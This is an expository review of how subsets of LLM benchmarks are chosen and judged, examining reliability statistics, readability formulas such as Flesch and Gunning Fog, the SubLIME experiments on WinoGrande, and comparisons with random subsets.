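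The KR-20 formula estimates reliability from a table of right and wrong answers. For SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found a reliability of 0.994 across all 134 systems, 0.940 across the top fifty, 0.722 across the top twenty and 0.475 across the top ten. By a common rule of thumb, reliability should be at least 0.9 for decisions about individuals and 0.7 for research on groups. The same 500 tasks therefore rank the whole field very reliably but the leaders poorly. Keeping only the 164 tasks on which the top ten differ would triple the spread of their scores but raise KR-20 only from 0.475 to about 0.477.

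More questions don't always bring high reliability either. In some benchmarks, another language model grades the answers, and its preferences add an error that more questions don't reduce. This error is the main problem on such benchmarks, and choosing better questions can't fix it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that with a single judge, reliability can't exceed 0.600 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench or 0.792 on Arena-Hard, even with unlimited questions. Adding a second judge often helps more than adding any number of questions.

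### Pairs of models and their order

Someone choosing between models may find it more useful to know what share of model pairs a benchmark can separate. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports that a test with about 160 accounting tasks distinguished 34 of the 36 pairs among nine models after correcting for multiple comparisons. Among the top thirty models on SWE-bench Verified, 194 of the 435 pairs were distinguishable without such a correction and only 41 with it.

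Whether two models count as separated also depends on the threshold. Kotawala requires a separation of about 2.8, at which a benchmark should find a significant difference four times out of five. By that standard, the Open LLM Leaderboard failed to separate 11 of 40 pairs, and the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro failed to separate 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in its top ten, despite having 12,032 questions. A paper that compares a subset with the full benchmark should use the same pairs, threshold and correction for both.

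A subset can also separate models clearly but in the wrong order. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), one method of choosing items from the mathematics benchmark GSM8K scored 1.43 on a measure of how far apart the models' scores were. Its rank agreement with the full benchmark was 0.733, where 1 means the same order, which corresponds to about 13% of model pairs being reversed. Another method scored lower on the same measure, at 1.30, but reproduced the full benchmark's ranking exactly.

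Selecting items using the results of the same models being compared makes this danger worse. If two SWE-bench neighbours differ on 61 tasks, with 31 won by the first system and 30 by the second, keeping only the first system's 31 wins would produce scores of 100% and 0%, the widest possible spread, from two systems that are practically tied. Real selection methods are less extreme, but any method that searches past results for items with large gaps will pick some whose gaps are due to chance. Researchers should therefore choose the items with one group of models and measure separation and rank preservation on another. Ling and colleagues add that items chosen from old results may lose their advantage over a random sample when the new models are much stronger.

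Low reliability limits how well two rankings can agree, even if both tests measure the same ability. The highest expected correlation is the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) uses this limit to compare nine ways of ranking 15 models by persuasiveness. For the eight reliable methods, the limit was at least 0.86. The actual correlations were far lower, so the methods disagreed about which models were persuasive by more than chance error can explain.

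A subset's agreement with the full benchmark can look too good because the full benchmark includes the subset. In the example with an average of 82%, scores on 100 random items should have a correlation of about 0.39 with scores on the other 900, but about 0.54 with scores on all 1,000. The second correlation is higher because the same lucky and unlucky answers count in both scores. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) checks a hard subset of 78 exam questions by dividing it into parts and comparing each part's ranking with the ranking on all 78. It reports that the order is stable, but the 78 questions include each part, so this agreement can also look too good. Comparing the parts with one another would avoid the overlap.

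Every study also needs random subsets of the same size as a control, to show how much of the wider spread comes from having fewer items. *HoloCosm* (2026) notes that random sampling gives the right score on average, but an evaluator who reuses a single subset may be stuck with a bad one. When the researchers drew ten random subsets from each of three benchmarks, the subsets varied substantially in quality. Studies should therefore compare a selected subset with the whole range of random results rather than with just one.

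### When fewer items are better than all of them

In the example, no subset beat the full benchmark because every item followed the same curve and differed only in difficulty. Under that assumption, the number of correct answers holds all the information about a model's ability that its answers provide. Real items also differ in discrimination, and some are faulty, so the plain average can give useful items too little weight and faulty ones too much.

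Suppose the example benchmark had 200 extra items worded so confusingly that every model guessed between two answers. They would add nothing to the expected difference in correct answers between the models of ability 2 and 4, but they would add so much chance error that removing them would raise the separation from 5.4 to 8.5. Items with wrong answer keys can do even more harm.

Heineman and colleagues found an improvement of this kind on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They ranked the subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and added them one at a time, starting with the best. The best 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full benchmark and predicted the order of the larger models 2.6 percentage points more accurately. Wrong answer keys may be part of the reason. An earlier check found errors in at least 5% of the sampled questions in 20 subjects, and 10 of those were among the 20 subjects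 with the lowest ratios. This is good evidence that a smaller test can be better, although the study used small research models rather than leading ones and selected whole subjects rather than individual hard questions.

*MetaEval* used results from 213 models to sort the items of five benchmarks into five groups by discrimination. The group with the highest discrimination had an average rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, and its scores had a standard deviation 17% higher than those of the lowest group, so a wider spread went with a better ranking. The lowest group tended to rank models in reverse, yet on the science benchmark GPQA it also had an unexpectedly wide spread, which the paper attributes to randomness or to accidental clues in the questions. An evaluator who judged by spread alone could have mistaken some of the worst GPQA items for good ones.

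A ranking from outside the benchmark provides a stronger test, because the full benchmark may rank models wrongly. *Lost in Benchmarks?* combined two public leaderboards into a reference ranking. One was Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. The researchers chose items by Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an item locates a model's ability. The ranking from these items matched the reference better than rankings from random subsets of the same size or from all the items together. People's votes reward style as well as correctness, so the reference is also an imperfect measure of ability.

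A benchmark can also keep all its items and weight them differently. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) divided each of five benchmarks into random halves ten times and ranked the models on each half, first by accuracy and then by an ability estimate from item response theory. On all five benchmarks, the ability rankings agreed better between halves than the accuracy rankings did. They also carried over better from GSM8K to the elementary mathematics questions in MMLU, which suggests that their consistency was not merely the same error repeated.

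All of these methods depend on which models are used to estimate discrimination. On SWE-bench Verified, discrimination across the full set of systems averaged 2.52 for the tasks that all or none of the top ten solved, but only 1.82 for the 164 tasks that separated the top ten. Choosing the tasks with the highest discrimination would therefore have favoured many that separate old systems from new ones but do not distinguish the top ten from one another.

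## Readability formulas as a measure of difficulty, and the WinoGrande experiment

Estimating difficulty from test results requires answers from many models, which a new benchmark doesn't have. A readability formula needs only the text of each question, and a computer can apply it to a whole benchmark in seconds. In 2024 the Hewlett Packard Labs team used four such measures to choose a tenth of WinoGrande. Model scores had clustered around 82% on the full benchmark, but they ranged from about 75% to 95% on the chosen tenth. Neither of the two papers on the experiment compares this range with the range on a random tenth.

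### What the formulas count

The team took its measures from research on human readers. Alam, Saranathan and colleagues, in *SubLIME*, a 2024 workshop paper, give three formulas. Flesch Reading Ease, from 1948, combines the average length of sentences with the average length of words:

Flesch = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

A high score means an easy text. The Gunning Fog index, from 1952, rises as a text gets harder, and its value corresponds roughly to a US school grade:

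Fog = 0.4 × (words / sentences + 100 × complex words / words)

Complex words are those with three or more syllables. The Dale-Chall formula uses vocabulary instead of syllables:

Dale-Chall = 0.1579 × (100 × difficult words / words) + 0.0496 × (words / sentences)

A word counts as difficult if it isn't on a list of roughly 3,000 words that American fourth-graders, aged nine or ten, know. The formula usually adds 3.6365 to the score when more than 5% of the words are difficult, but the version in the paper omits this term. The team's fourth measure is the share of difficult words.

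IEEE's *Readability metrics* explains that researchers checked each formula against reading-comprehension data from its own period, and that each works well for the kind of text it was made for. The Dale-Chall list describes schoolchildren's vocabulary. Fog is popular for business writing, according to Machine Learning Mastery's *7 readability features for your next machine learning model*. All the formulas estimate comprehension from surface features and do not account for syntax, coherence or what the reader already knows.

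Readability formulas also need a reasonable amount of text, and a benchmark question is often a single sentence. The software package *py readability metrics* requires at least 100 words. According to the documentation on ecosyste.ms for another package, textstat, results from a related formula, SMOG, are statistically invalid for texts of fewer than 30 sentences.

The WinoGrande item about Sarah the surgeon shows how much one word can change the readability scores of a short text. Apart from the blank, the item has 14 words and 23 syllables, and two of the words, "Maria" and "easier", have three syllables. Its Flesch score is 53.6 and its Fog score is 11.3. The twin item replaces "easier" with "harder", which removes one syllable and one complex word. This raises Flesch to 59.7 and lowers Fog to 8.5. Fog therefore rates the twin as almost three school grades easier to read, although both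 versions require the same reasoning about who gets which cases. In a 100-word passage, replacing one complex word with a simpler one would change Fog by only 0.4.

The full Dale-Chall formula is even less stable on short items. In any item of fewer than 20 words, one difficult word is more than 5% of the text, so the formula adds the extra 3.6365 to the score. A 14-word sentence scores 0.7 with no difficult words and 5.5 with one.

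### From scores to a subset

To choose a subset, the evaluator computes a readability score for every item and keeps the 10% that are hardest to read (with Flesch, those with the lowest scores). The evaluator then scores every model on the same subset. The leaderboard data included the models' answers to individual items, so Alam and colleagues could calculate scores on any subset without rerunning the models. They write that they selected the most challenging examples by each measure, but they don't give an exact rule for the cut-off or for ties.

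Sorting by Fog score can rank items highly for their length as much as their vocabulary. A one-sentence item of 20 short words scores 8.0, the same as a ten-word sentence with one complex word. Neither sentence length nor word length shows how hard it is to fill the blank in a WinoGrande item.

Alam and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues in the longer paper, compare their approach to the International Mathematical Olympiad, which identifies top talent with only six problems. The comparison supports the idea that a few good questions can separate strong candidates, but not that readability is a good way to choose them, because an extremely hard olympiad problem can be one short, plainly worded sentence.

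### The readability scores of TruthfulQA questions

As an illustration, Alam and colleagues list the four easiest and three hardest questions in TruthfulQA by their measures. "Can pigs fly?" is at the easy end. It has three words, three syllables and one sentence, so the formulas give

Flesch = 206.835 − 1.015 × 3 − 84.6 × 1 = 119.2

Fog = 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

The paper's table has 135.10 and 3.6 instead.

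Code in a tutorial on the programming site GeeksforGeeks would account for both figures. It counts the question mark as a word, which makes four words and 0.75 syllables per word, and it rounds the latter to 0.8. It also adds 5 inside the brackets of the Fog formula, a term that the standard version in the software library textacy doesn't have. The results are then

Flesch = 206.835 − 1.015 × 4 − 84.6 × 0.8 = 135.10

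Fog = 0.4 × (4 + 5) = 3.6

The same steps reproduce the Flesch, Fog and Dale-Chall scores of the other three easy questions if the syllable counter counts "CEOs" as one syllable. The 12 matching scores are unlikely to be a coincidence, although the paper doesn't name its software and the tutorial's Dale-Chall function has errors that must be corrected before it will run.

The table's "difficulty percentage" is also puzzling. The hardest question, which asks for the name of a university that New Zealanders might describe as old and famous, has a value of 1.00. If this were the share of difficult words, none of the question's words would be on the fourth-graders' list, yet they include "one", "school" and "name".

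The tutorial's code counts a word as difficult if it has at least two syllables and isn't a very common word such as "about". By that definition, the Fog scores of the three hardest questions imply 19, 15 and 14 difficult words. Dividing these counts by 19 gives 1.00, 0.789 and 0.737, and the table has 1.00, 0.78 and 0.73. The column therefore probably contains the number of difficult words, scaled so that the highest count in the benchmark equals 1. Such a count favours long questions, so a long question made up mostly of familiar words can rank above a short one full of rare words.

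Only some of these departures from the formulas would change which items end up in a subset. Adding the same amount to every Fog score doesn't change the order. Rounding syllables per word to one decimal is more serious, because each step of 0.1 changes the Flesch score by 8.5 points, and many short questions of similar length would tie. Treating two-syllable words as complex also changes the order. If the team used the same code for WinoGrande, someone who followed the published formulas would get a different subset.

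The table also shows that readability scores don't reflect how hard it is to spot a false premise. "Which blood type makes the best CEOs?" is among the four easiest questions because its words are short and common, but a model can fail it by accepting the premise that blood type affects how well someone runs a company.

### The WinoGrande results

Xu and colleagues called their method SubLIME and the variant that selects difficult questions SubLIME-D. To get a range of models, they picked every twentieth model from the top 1,000 on the leaderboard, for a total of 50. They then applied the four readability measures to WinoGrande and kept 10% of the items.

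On the full benchmark, the 50 scores were tightly packed around an average of 82%. On the subsets, they ranged from about 75% to 95%, with only two models at the high end. The papers give this single range for all four measures together. Alam and colleagues say that "some" of the methods can widen the distribution, which suggests that others did not. The workshop paper presents the findings under the heading "Preliminary Results", and the team planned to try more benchmarks. Xu and colleagues report the same range without the word "preliminary", and WinoGrande is still the only language benchmark for which they report a wider spread.

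The paper's stated aim is to find subsets with a more diverse distribution of scores, as opposed to "consistently high error rates across models". This is sensible, but a readability formula has no information about which models fail an item, so it can't target items on which strong and weak models differ. The team could only check afterwards whether the scores spread out.

That check reduces the main practical advantage of readability, which is that the scores require no test results. Choosing between four measures by the spread they produce does require them, and it also favours whichever measure gave the widest spread by chance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best sampling method for each new benchmark takes some exploration with enough models.

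The reported range also gives little evidence that the chosen items were harder for the models. Harder items should generally have lowered scores, yet the range extends from 7 points below the full-benchmark average to 13 points above it. Only two models were at the high end, so most scores may still have dropped, but the papers don't give the average score on the subsets.

Both 2024 papers support the use of readability as a measure of difficulty by citing an article by John Smith and Lisa Johnson, "Strategies for Difficulty Sampling Providing Diversity in Datasets". The reference places it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, volume 10, 2020, pages 100 to 120, but volume 10 appeared in 2009. That volume's contents list has no article with this title, and the page numbers fall within two articles on unrelated mathematical topics. A web search for the exact title finds nothing.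 The article may exist under other publication details, but the reference as printed doesn't lead to any evidence that readability predicts which questions are hard for language models.

### How much spread a random tenth would produce

If readability is unrelated to which WinoGrande items models fail, a subset chosen by readability should spread the models' scores about as much as a random subset does.

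A tenth of the 1,267 validation items is about 127. For a model with 82% accuracy, the standard error rises from 1.1 percentage points on the full set to

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 127) = 3.4 points

This treats the 127 items as a sample from an unlimited pool. A model's score on a random tenth typically differs from its score on all 1,267 items by slightly less, 3.2 points, because the full set includes the subset.

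Even 3.2 points overstates how far chance pushes the models apart, because all 50 answer the same items and only errors that differ from model to model increase the spread. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, analyse this for subsets drawn at random. They make the simplifying assumption that every pair of models has the same correlation ρ between its results across items. It follows that the part of the error that spreads the models apart has a standard deviation of

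√( (N − k) / (k(N − 1)) ) × √( p(1 − p) ) × √(1 − ρ)

where N is the number of items in the full benchmark, k the number in the subset and p the accuracy. If ρ is 0, the models' errors are unrelated and the result for WinoGrande is 3.2 points. If ρ is 1, the models all fail the same items and the spread doesn't grow at all. Across the benchmarks in that study, ρ was generally positive. The researchers attribute this to similar model designs, overlapping training data and the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

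The table shows how this affects the range of 50 scores. It is based on the highest and lowest of 50 values from a normal distribution being about 4.5 standard deviations apart on average. The third column assumes that all 50 models have the same score on the full benchmark. The last column assumes that their full-benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, which would give a range of about 9 points.

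| ρ | Standard deviation added by chance (points) | Range on a random tenth, equal models (points) | Range on a random tenth, models that differ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 14.6 | 17.1 |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 12.6 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 13.7 |
| 0.75 | 1.6 | 7.3 | 11.6 |

Even 50 equally good models could therefore have scores 7 to 15 points apart on a random tenth of WinoGrande. With modest real differences, the expected range is about 12 to 17 points, not far below the reported 20. But the calculation treats the items as independent. WinoGrande's twin items have nearly the same text, so a readability subset may contain more complete pairs than a random one. If models tend to get both twins right or both wrong, chance would widen the range more than the table shows.

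In the workshop paper, Alam and colleagues also tested a random 10% of WinoGrande while looking for subsets that reproduce the full ranking. The models' ranks on that subset correlated with their ranks on the full benchmark at 0.82. In random sampling, the correlation of scores is approximately the standard deviation on the full set divided by the standard deviation on the subset. If the same holds roughly for ranks, a random tenth widened the standard deviation of the models' scores by a factor of about 1/0.82, or 1.22. A range of 10 points on the full benchmark would then become about 12, and a range would have to be about 16 points to become 20.

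The readability subsets may therefore have spread the scores more than chance would. But the evidence is weak, because the range depends on the most extreme scores, and only two models were at the top. A standard deviation for each subset would be more informative. The team could also have drawn 1,000 random tenths of the items and counted how many spread the scores as widely as the readability subsets did. This would have required no further testing, because the team already had all 50 models' answers to every item.

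The papers also don't report how well the readability subsets of WinoGrande preserved model rankings, although they report this for the random, clustering and text-quality methods. This omission matters particularly on WinoGrande, where the random tenth had its lowest correlation of the six benchmarks. Choosing items by their text could make the ranking much worse than choosing them at random. When the team grouped WinoGrande items statistically by topic and sampled from the groups, the correlation fell to 0.42. The best method at the 10% rate, which favoured varied vocabulary, reached 0.83, practically the same as random.

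### From wider scores to matching rankings

The team used readability again in *SubLIME* (Saranathan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a longer study presented at the language-processing conference ACL. Their goal was now to find a subset that ranks models in the same order as the full benchmark, rather than one that spreads the models' scores further apart. Readability helps to predict whether a candidate subset will preserve that order.

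The method is for new benchmarks on which only a few models have been tested. It uses the results of 5, 10 or 20 of these models, which the paper calls anchor models, together with three numbers calculated from the text of each item. The team uses the Fog score as a measure of difficulty. It now uses the Flesch score as a measure of quality, on the grounds that readable text tends to be clear. The third number is the distance between the item's text and the centre of a group of similar items, measured with the language model BERT.

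The division between difficulty and quality is questionable. Flesch and Fog both combine sentence length with a measure of word length, so they contain largely the same information, with opposite signs. In 2024 the team had used both as measures of difficulty. It chose them for the new method by testing whether their scores across the items were normally distributed. A normal distribution is convenient for training a network, but it doesn't show whether a high Fog score makes an item hard for a model.

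The researchers trained a neural network on data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They had results for 313 models on ten benchmarks and set 100 of the models aside for the final test. The procedure was as follows:

1. For each benchmark, they drew about 9,000 candidate subsets with nine sampling methods. Each subset contained 20% of the items.
2. They described every subset by the three text measures and the anchor models' answers. To make benchmarks of different sizes comparable, they grouped the items of each subset into 100 clusters.
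3. They trained the network to predict how closely the model ranking on a subset would match the ranking on the full benchmark. It learned from eight benchmarks at a time, and they tested it on the other two.
4. For a new benchmark, they kept the nine candidate subsets with the mix of text measures most similar to that of the full benchmark. The network then picked one of them.
5. They ranked the 100 reserved models on that subset and compared the order with the full ranking.

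Keeping subsets that resemble the full benchmark is the opposite of SubLIME-D's approach. This step would probably exclude a subset made up only of the items with the highest Fog scores, because its mix of difficulty would be very different from the full benchmark's. The paper's results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, may explain the change: subsets whose difficulty profile differed more from the full benchmark's reproduced its ranking less well.

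### Comparison with random subsets

The paper compares the method with two versions of random selection. In the plain version, the researchers drew 20% of the items at random. In the other, they drew 1,000 random subsets and used the same filter and network to pick one. The paper also compares the method with TinyBenchmarks, which chooses items by applying item response theory to earlier models' answers. The table gives rank correlations, in percent, for the 100 reserved models, with 10 anchor models.

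| Benchmark | SubLIME | Random, picked by the network | Plain random | TinyBenchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 66.9 | 61.1 | 52.8 | 59.8 |
| MuSR | 82.8 | 72.3 | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| WinoGrande | 96.4 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| MATH | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 96.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| ARC (school science) | 99.0 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 97.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 99.1 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 97.1 |
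| GSM8K | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 98.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.6 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 96.0 |
| HellaSwag | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.6 |

On eight of the ten benchmarks, SubLIME and a plain random subset are within about one point of each other, and the random subset is slightly ahead on four of those eight. On the other two, SubLIME leads by 14 points on GPQA and by 9 on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. On WinoGrande, the network did equally well with random candidates and with those from all nine sampling methods.

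Those leads depend partly on luck. Random selection doesn't use anchor models, so its results with 10 and 20 anchors should differ only by chance. They were 52.8% and 64.9% on GPQA, and 95.3% and 87.6% on WinoGrande, so a new random draw can change the figure by 8 to 12 points. SubLIME's 66.9% on GPQA is far above the lower random result but only two points above the higher one. With 20 anchors, SubLIME reached 74.4% on GPQA, still the best result in the study for that benchmark, but its MuSR figure fell from 82.8% to 77.9%, only about three points above random selection. Repeating each comparison many times would show how large the real advantage is.

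In Saranathan and colleagues' table of results with five anchor models, random selection has the highest correlation on MuSR, at 77.0%, compared with 74.6% for SubLIME and 63.0% for TinyBenchmarks. On GPQA, it is below SubLIME but above TinyBenchmarks. However, they write that random selection did worse than both methods on both benchmarks.

The researchers attribute the low correlations on GPQA and MuSR to the variety and complexity of the questions. Another possible reason is that many of the 100 reserved models are small or old, such as GPT-2 from 2019, and probably did little better than guess on GPQA's science questions. If many models have nearly the same ability on a benchmark, even a perfectly chosen fifth of the items can't reliably reproduce their order.

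The same mix of models makes the other correlations look impressive, because almost any subset of WinoGrande will rank GPT-2 below Llama 3 70B. In the 2024 experiment, which drew its models from the leaderboard's top 1,000, a random tenth of the items reached a correlation of only 0.82. The newer study also kept twice as many items, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But a correlation of 96% across 100 models of very different strength doesn't show that a subset can rank the strongest models.

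Random selection has done well in later work too. Across 44 text benchmarks in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, scores on a random tenth of the items differed from the full scores by an average of 3.2 points, about the same as the 3.3 points for TinyBenchmarks. The paper cites SubLIME (2025) as an example of how well random sampling can work. Its own method, BestRand, draws 128 random subsets and keeps the one on which five test models' scores are closest to their scores on a larger pool of items. This reduced the average difference to 2.7 points without using any measure of the text.

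### What readability contributes to the 2025 method

The comparisons with random subsets test the whole method, so they can't show what the Fog score adds. To find that out, the researchers would have to retrain the network without Fog and see whether it chose worse subsets. The appendix section on the separate contributions of the three text measures instead reports how each measure correlates with model performance on GPQA. The individual correlations were weak, and a combination of all three did better. The team found that some GPQA questions with easy vocabulary counted as high quality even though they were unclear, and this lack of clarity may have made them harder for models.

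The paper's main example gives more support to readability as a measure of difficulty. It compares four questions from BIG-Bench Hard. Two ask for a film similar to several others and have high Fog scores, and more than 80% of models failed them. The other two ask how many animals someone has and have low Fog scores, and fewer than 10% of models failed them. But the tasks differ, and recommending a film may be harder than counting animals for reasons unrelated to the wording. Within the film pair, more models failed the question with the slightly lower Fog score.

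The appendix also charts subsets chosen by Fog and by Flesch on MMLU-Pro and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text. The researchers chose items across a range of readability scores instead of only the hardest. Subsets of 10% or more of the benchmark had rank correlations with the full benchmark of about 0.99 or higher, as did random subsets. The distribution of scores moved by little more than a percentage point, so choosing items by readability preserved the models' rankings in these tests but didn't spread their scores out.

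At least one later project kept SubLIME's approach to sampling and replaced its measure of difficulty. *SciCustom* (2026), a framework for building custom tests of scientific ability, groups similar questions in the way SubLIME does and still uses Flesch as a measure of text quality. For difficulty, it uses perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a low probability to the correct answer after reading the question:

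difficulty = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(token i of the answer | question and earlier tokens) )

Here n is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the answer. Two questions with equally long words and sentences have the same Flesch score, but their perplexities can be very different if one answer is predictable to a model and the other is not. Computing perplexity requires running a language model on every question, and the difficulty estimate depends on the choice of model.

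## How well a question's text predicts whether a model fails it

Readability formulas can pick out hard questions only if models fail hard-to-read questions more often. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,560 multiple-choice questions from mock exams for the CFA, a professional qualification in finance. They calculated a Flesch readability score for every question and compared the questions that GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini answered correctly with those they got wrong. For each model, the median scores of the two groups were almost the same. The researchers concluded that a question's readability didn't affect how hard it was for the models.

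The team shows this in a plot without a correlation or significance test, but the result still limits how strong the relation can be. Without study materials, o1 got about 140 of the questions wrong. If its errors had a correlation of just 0.1 with the Flesch scores, the average scores of the questions it got right and wrong would differ by about a third of a standard deviation, which should be visible in the plot.

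The level of the exam mattered much more. GPT-4o scored 79% on Level I and 60% on Level II, and o1 fell from 95% on Level I to 79% on Level III. The average question has 146 characters at Level I and more than 2,000 at the higher levels, where questions come with a case description and tables. Flesch scores don't reflect this added material because they depend only on average sentence and word length. Even when o1 could look things up in the official curriculum, gaps in its knowledge caused more than 70% of its errors at Levels II and III.

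Readability also did not significantly predict accuracy on a different kind of task. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), models had to identify features of rituals in written descriptions with Fog scores from 6.4 to 19.9, or from primary school to postgraduate level. The length of a description did predict accuracy. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of length reduced by 42% the odds that a model correctly rejected an absent feature.

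### A positive result on mathematics word problems

Readability helped predict model failures in one study of GSM8K, a set of elementary mathematics problems. In *What Makes Math Word Problems Challenging for LLMs?*, Srivatsa and Kochmar (2024) ran four open models from 2023 five times on each problem. They trained simple classifiers to predict which problems a model would always solve and which it would never solve, using features of the wording, the mathematics and the outside knowledge required. The number of noun phrases in the question was the most useful feature by a clear margin. The Flesch-Kincaid grade, a readability measure that converts sentence and word length into a US school grade, was also among the ten most useful.

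Long or dense text may predict failure for two reasons. A problem that mentions more people, objects and quantities usually takes more steps to solve, and the wording itself may also cause errors. To separate the two, Srivatsa and Kochmar sorted the problems into 100 groups, so that the problems in each group had nearly the same mathematical features. In one group of 51 problems, the models' success rate had a correlation of −0.51 with the reading grade, so wording seems to matter even when the mathematics is similar. But they chose this group as a notable example, and the correlation is probably weaker in a typical group.

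The classifiers' accuracy shows how well all the features together predict whether a model fails a question. The table compares the classifiers with always guessing the more common outcome, and with a version of RoBERTa trained on the text of the question and its worked solution. All figures are percentages of correct predictions.

| Model taking the test | Guessing the more common outcome | Best feature-based classifier | RoBERTa |
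|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 71.9 | 76.7 | 81.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.1 | 71.7 | 75.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5 | 81.4 | 83.8 |
| MetaMath 13B | 71.6 | 74.4 | 70.1 |

The feature-based classifiers beat guessing by about 12 points for Llama 2 70B but by only 3 to 5 points for the other models. These gains overstate how well the question alone predicts failure, because several of the mathematical features come from the worked solution. The study also left out problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, which are likely the hardest to classify.

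One of the paper's examples also shows that a longer question can be easier. Llama 2 70B failed a problem about which of two boxes of macaroni costs less per ounce. The model solved it when the researchers added a sentence stating that a dollar is 100 cents.

### Long questions and hard exams

Several studies have found that models do worse on longer questions. In *Can LLMs Solve longer Math Word Problems Better?* (2024), the GSM8K problems that GPT-3.5 failed tended to be longer than those it solved. The researchers also tested whether longer problems were harder in themselves. They found no significant relation (P = 0.15) and concluded that difficulty could not explain the result, but a non-significant result doesn't rule out a relation. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) also found higher failure rates on longer problems, and the effect was similar for all the models tested.

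Such correlations can mislead if the data mix easy and hard exams. *Sailing the Seven Seas*, a 2023 study of ChatGPT, used 300 questions from each of six countries' medical licensing exams. ChatGPT answered 73% of the Italian questions correctly and 22% of the French ones. Within each of these exams, the questions it got wrong were somewhat longer. Calculated from the published averages, the correlation between question length and a correct answer is about −0.16 for Italy and −0.13 for France.

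Combining the two exams changes the correlation to about −0.24, because the French questions are longer on average and ChatGPT did far worse on them. In the combined set, length roughly indicates which exam a question comes from, but it is no better at predicting which questions are hard within either exam. The US questions were the longest, averaging 726 characters compared with 381 for the French ones, yet ChatGPT did better on them.

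*Beyond Context Length* (2026) compares several ways of forecasting a model's score on a question, using four models' answers to 6,550 questions about long texts. Knowing only the length reduced the forecasting error by 0.60% compared with always giving the same forecast. Knowing the task and the model reduced it by 5.77%, which was most of the reduction the researchers achieved. Adding length brought the reduction to 5.83%, and adding three more properties of each question, which the paper calls scope, dispersion and depth, brought it to 6.38%.

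An evaluator who selects the longest or least readable questions from a mixed benchmark may therefore end up with questions mostly from one subject. If that subject is hard, scores will drop, but the evaluator will have selected a hard subject rather than the hard questions within each subject.

### Easy to read but hard to solve

Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) estimated the difficulty of mathematics contest problems from the share of students who solved them in *Easy2Hard-Bench*. One example that is harder than at least 70% of the problems in the collection asks how many different integers a 16-by-16 table can contain if no row or column has more than four different ones. An easier example, harder than only about 11% of the problems, asks how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes if one takes 20 seconds per cupcake and the other 30.

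The Fog scores put these two problems in the right order, with 11.5 for the table and about 7.0 for the cupcakes. But the difference comes entirely from the words "integers" and "maximum" and from slightly longer sentences. Replacing "integers" with "numbers" and "maximum" with "largest" lowers the table problem's score to 6.8, just below the cupcake problem, without changing the solution. The original version also scores almost the same as the WinoGrande sentence about Sarah the surgeon (11.3), which requires no mathematics.

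### Readability formulas and human readers

The formulas are also imperfect at measuring readability, their original purpose. In *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4*, Trott and Rivière (2024) used 4,724 English excerpts of 140 to 200 words, each with a readability score based on teachers' comparisons of pairs of excerpts. Trott and Rivière asked GPT-4 Turbo to rate every excerpt from 1 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.76 with the teachers' scores and predicted them better than the traditional formulas did.

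Language models don't always predict reading difficulty better than readability formulas. Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, cite a study by Grossman and Chen in which language models beat the best formula on only 6 of 14 data sets. In Thieffry and Martinc's own tests, average sentence length alone correlated at 0.95 with the reading level of news articles in the Newsela collection. Editors had made the easier versions of these articles partly by shortening sentences, so the correlation reflects their editing. The correlation was 0.60 on a second set of rewritten articles and 0.34 on Slovenian school textbooks. The language model they tested most fully reached 0.75 on the textbooks but did worse than sentence length on both sets of rewritten articles.

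A better measure of readability could help in choosing reading-comprehension questions. It would help less with the CFA exams, where the models failed mostly because they lacked knowledge, or with the table problem, which is hard however clearly it is worded.

### Predicting how hard a question is for students

Teachers and testing companies have long wanted to know how hard a question is before students try it. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) describes work from 1981 that used surface features of reading tests to predict the share of students who would answer correctly. Later researchers used embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. In 2020, a system based on BERT sorted programming problems into two difficulty levels with 67% accuracy. In 2024, the BEA workshop on language technology for education held a shared task on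 predicting the difficulty of multiple-choice questions.

*A quantitative study of NLP approaches to question difficulty estimation* (Benedetto, 2023) compared the main methods on three sets of questions. One method combined seven readability formulas, with weights learned from examples. Another retrained BERT on the text of the questions and, where available, the answer options. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and labelled difficulty on questions not used for training.

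| Questions | Source of the difficulty labels | Readability formulas | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading (RACE++) | three levels assigned by hand | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| School science (ARC) | school grade, 3 to 9 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics (ASSISTments) | students' answers | 0.23 | 0.44 |

The formulas worked best where reading is the skill being tested. Even there, simpler counts, such as the number and length of words and sentences, did better, scoring 0.65. The high figures for reading also call for caution, because the labels are levels assigned by hand rather than measures of how many students failed each question. A text written for older students tends to have longer words and sentences whether or not they find the question about it hard.

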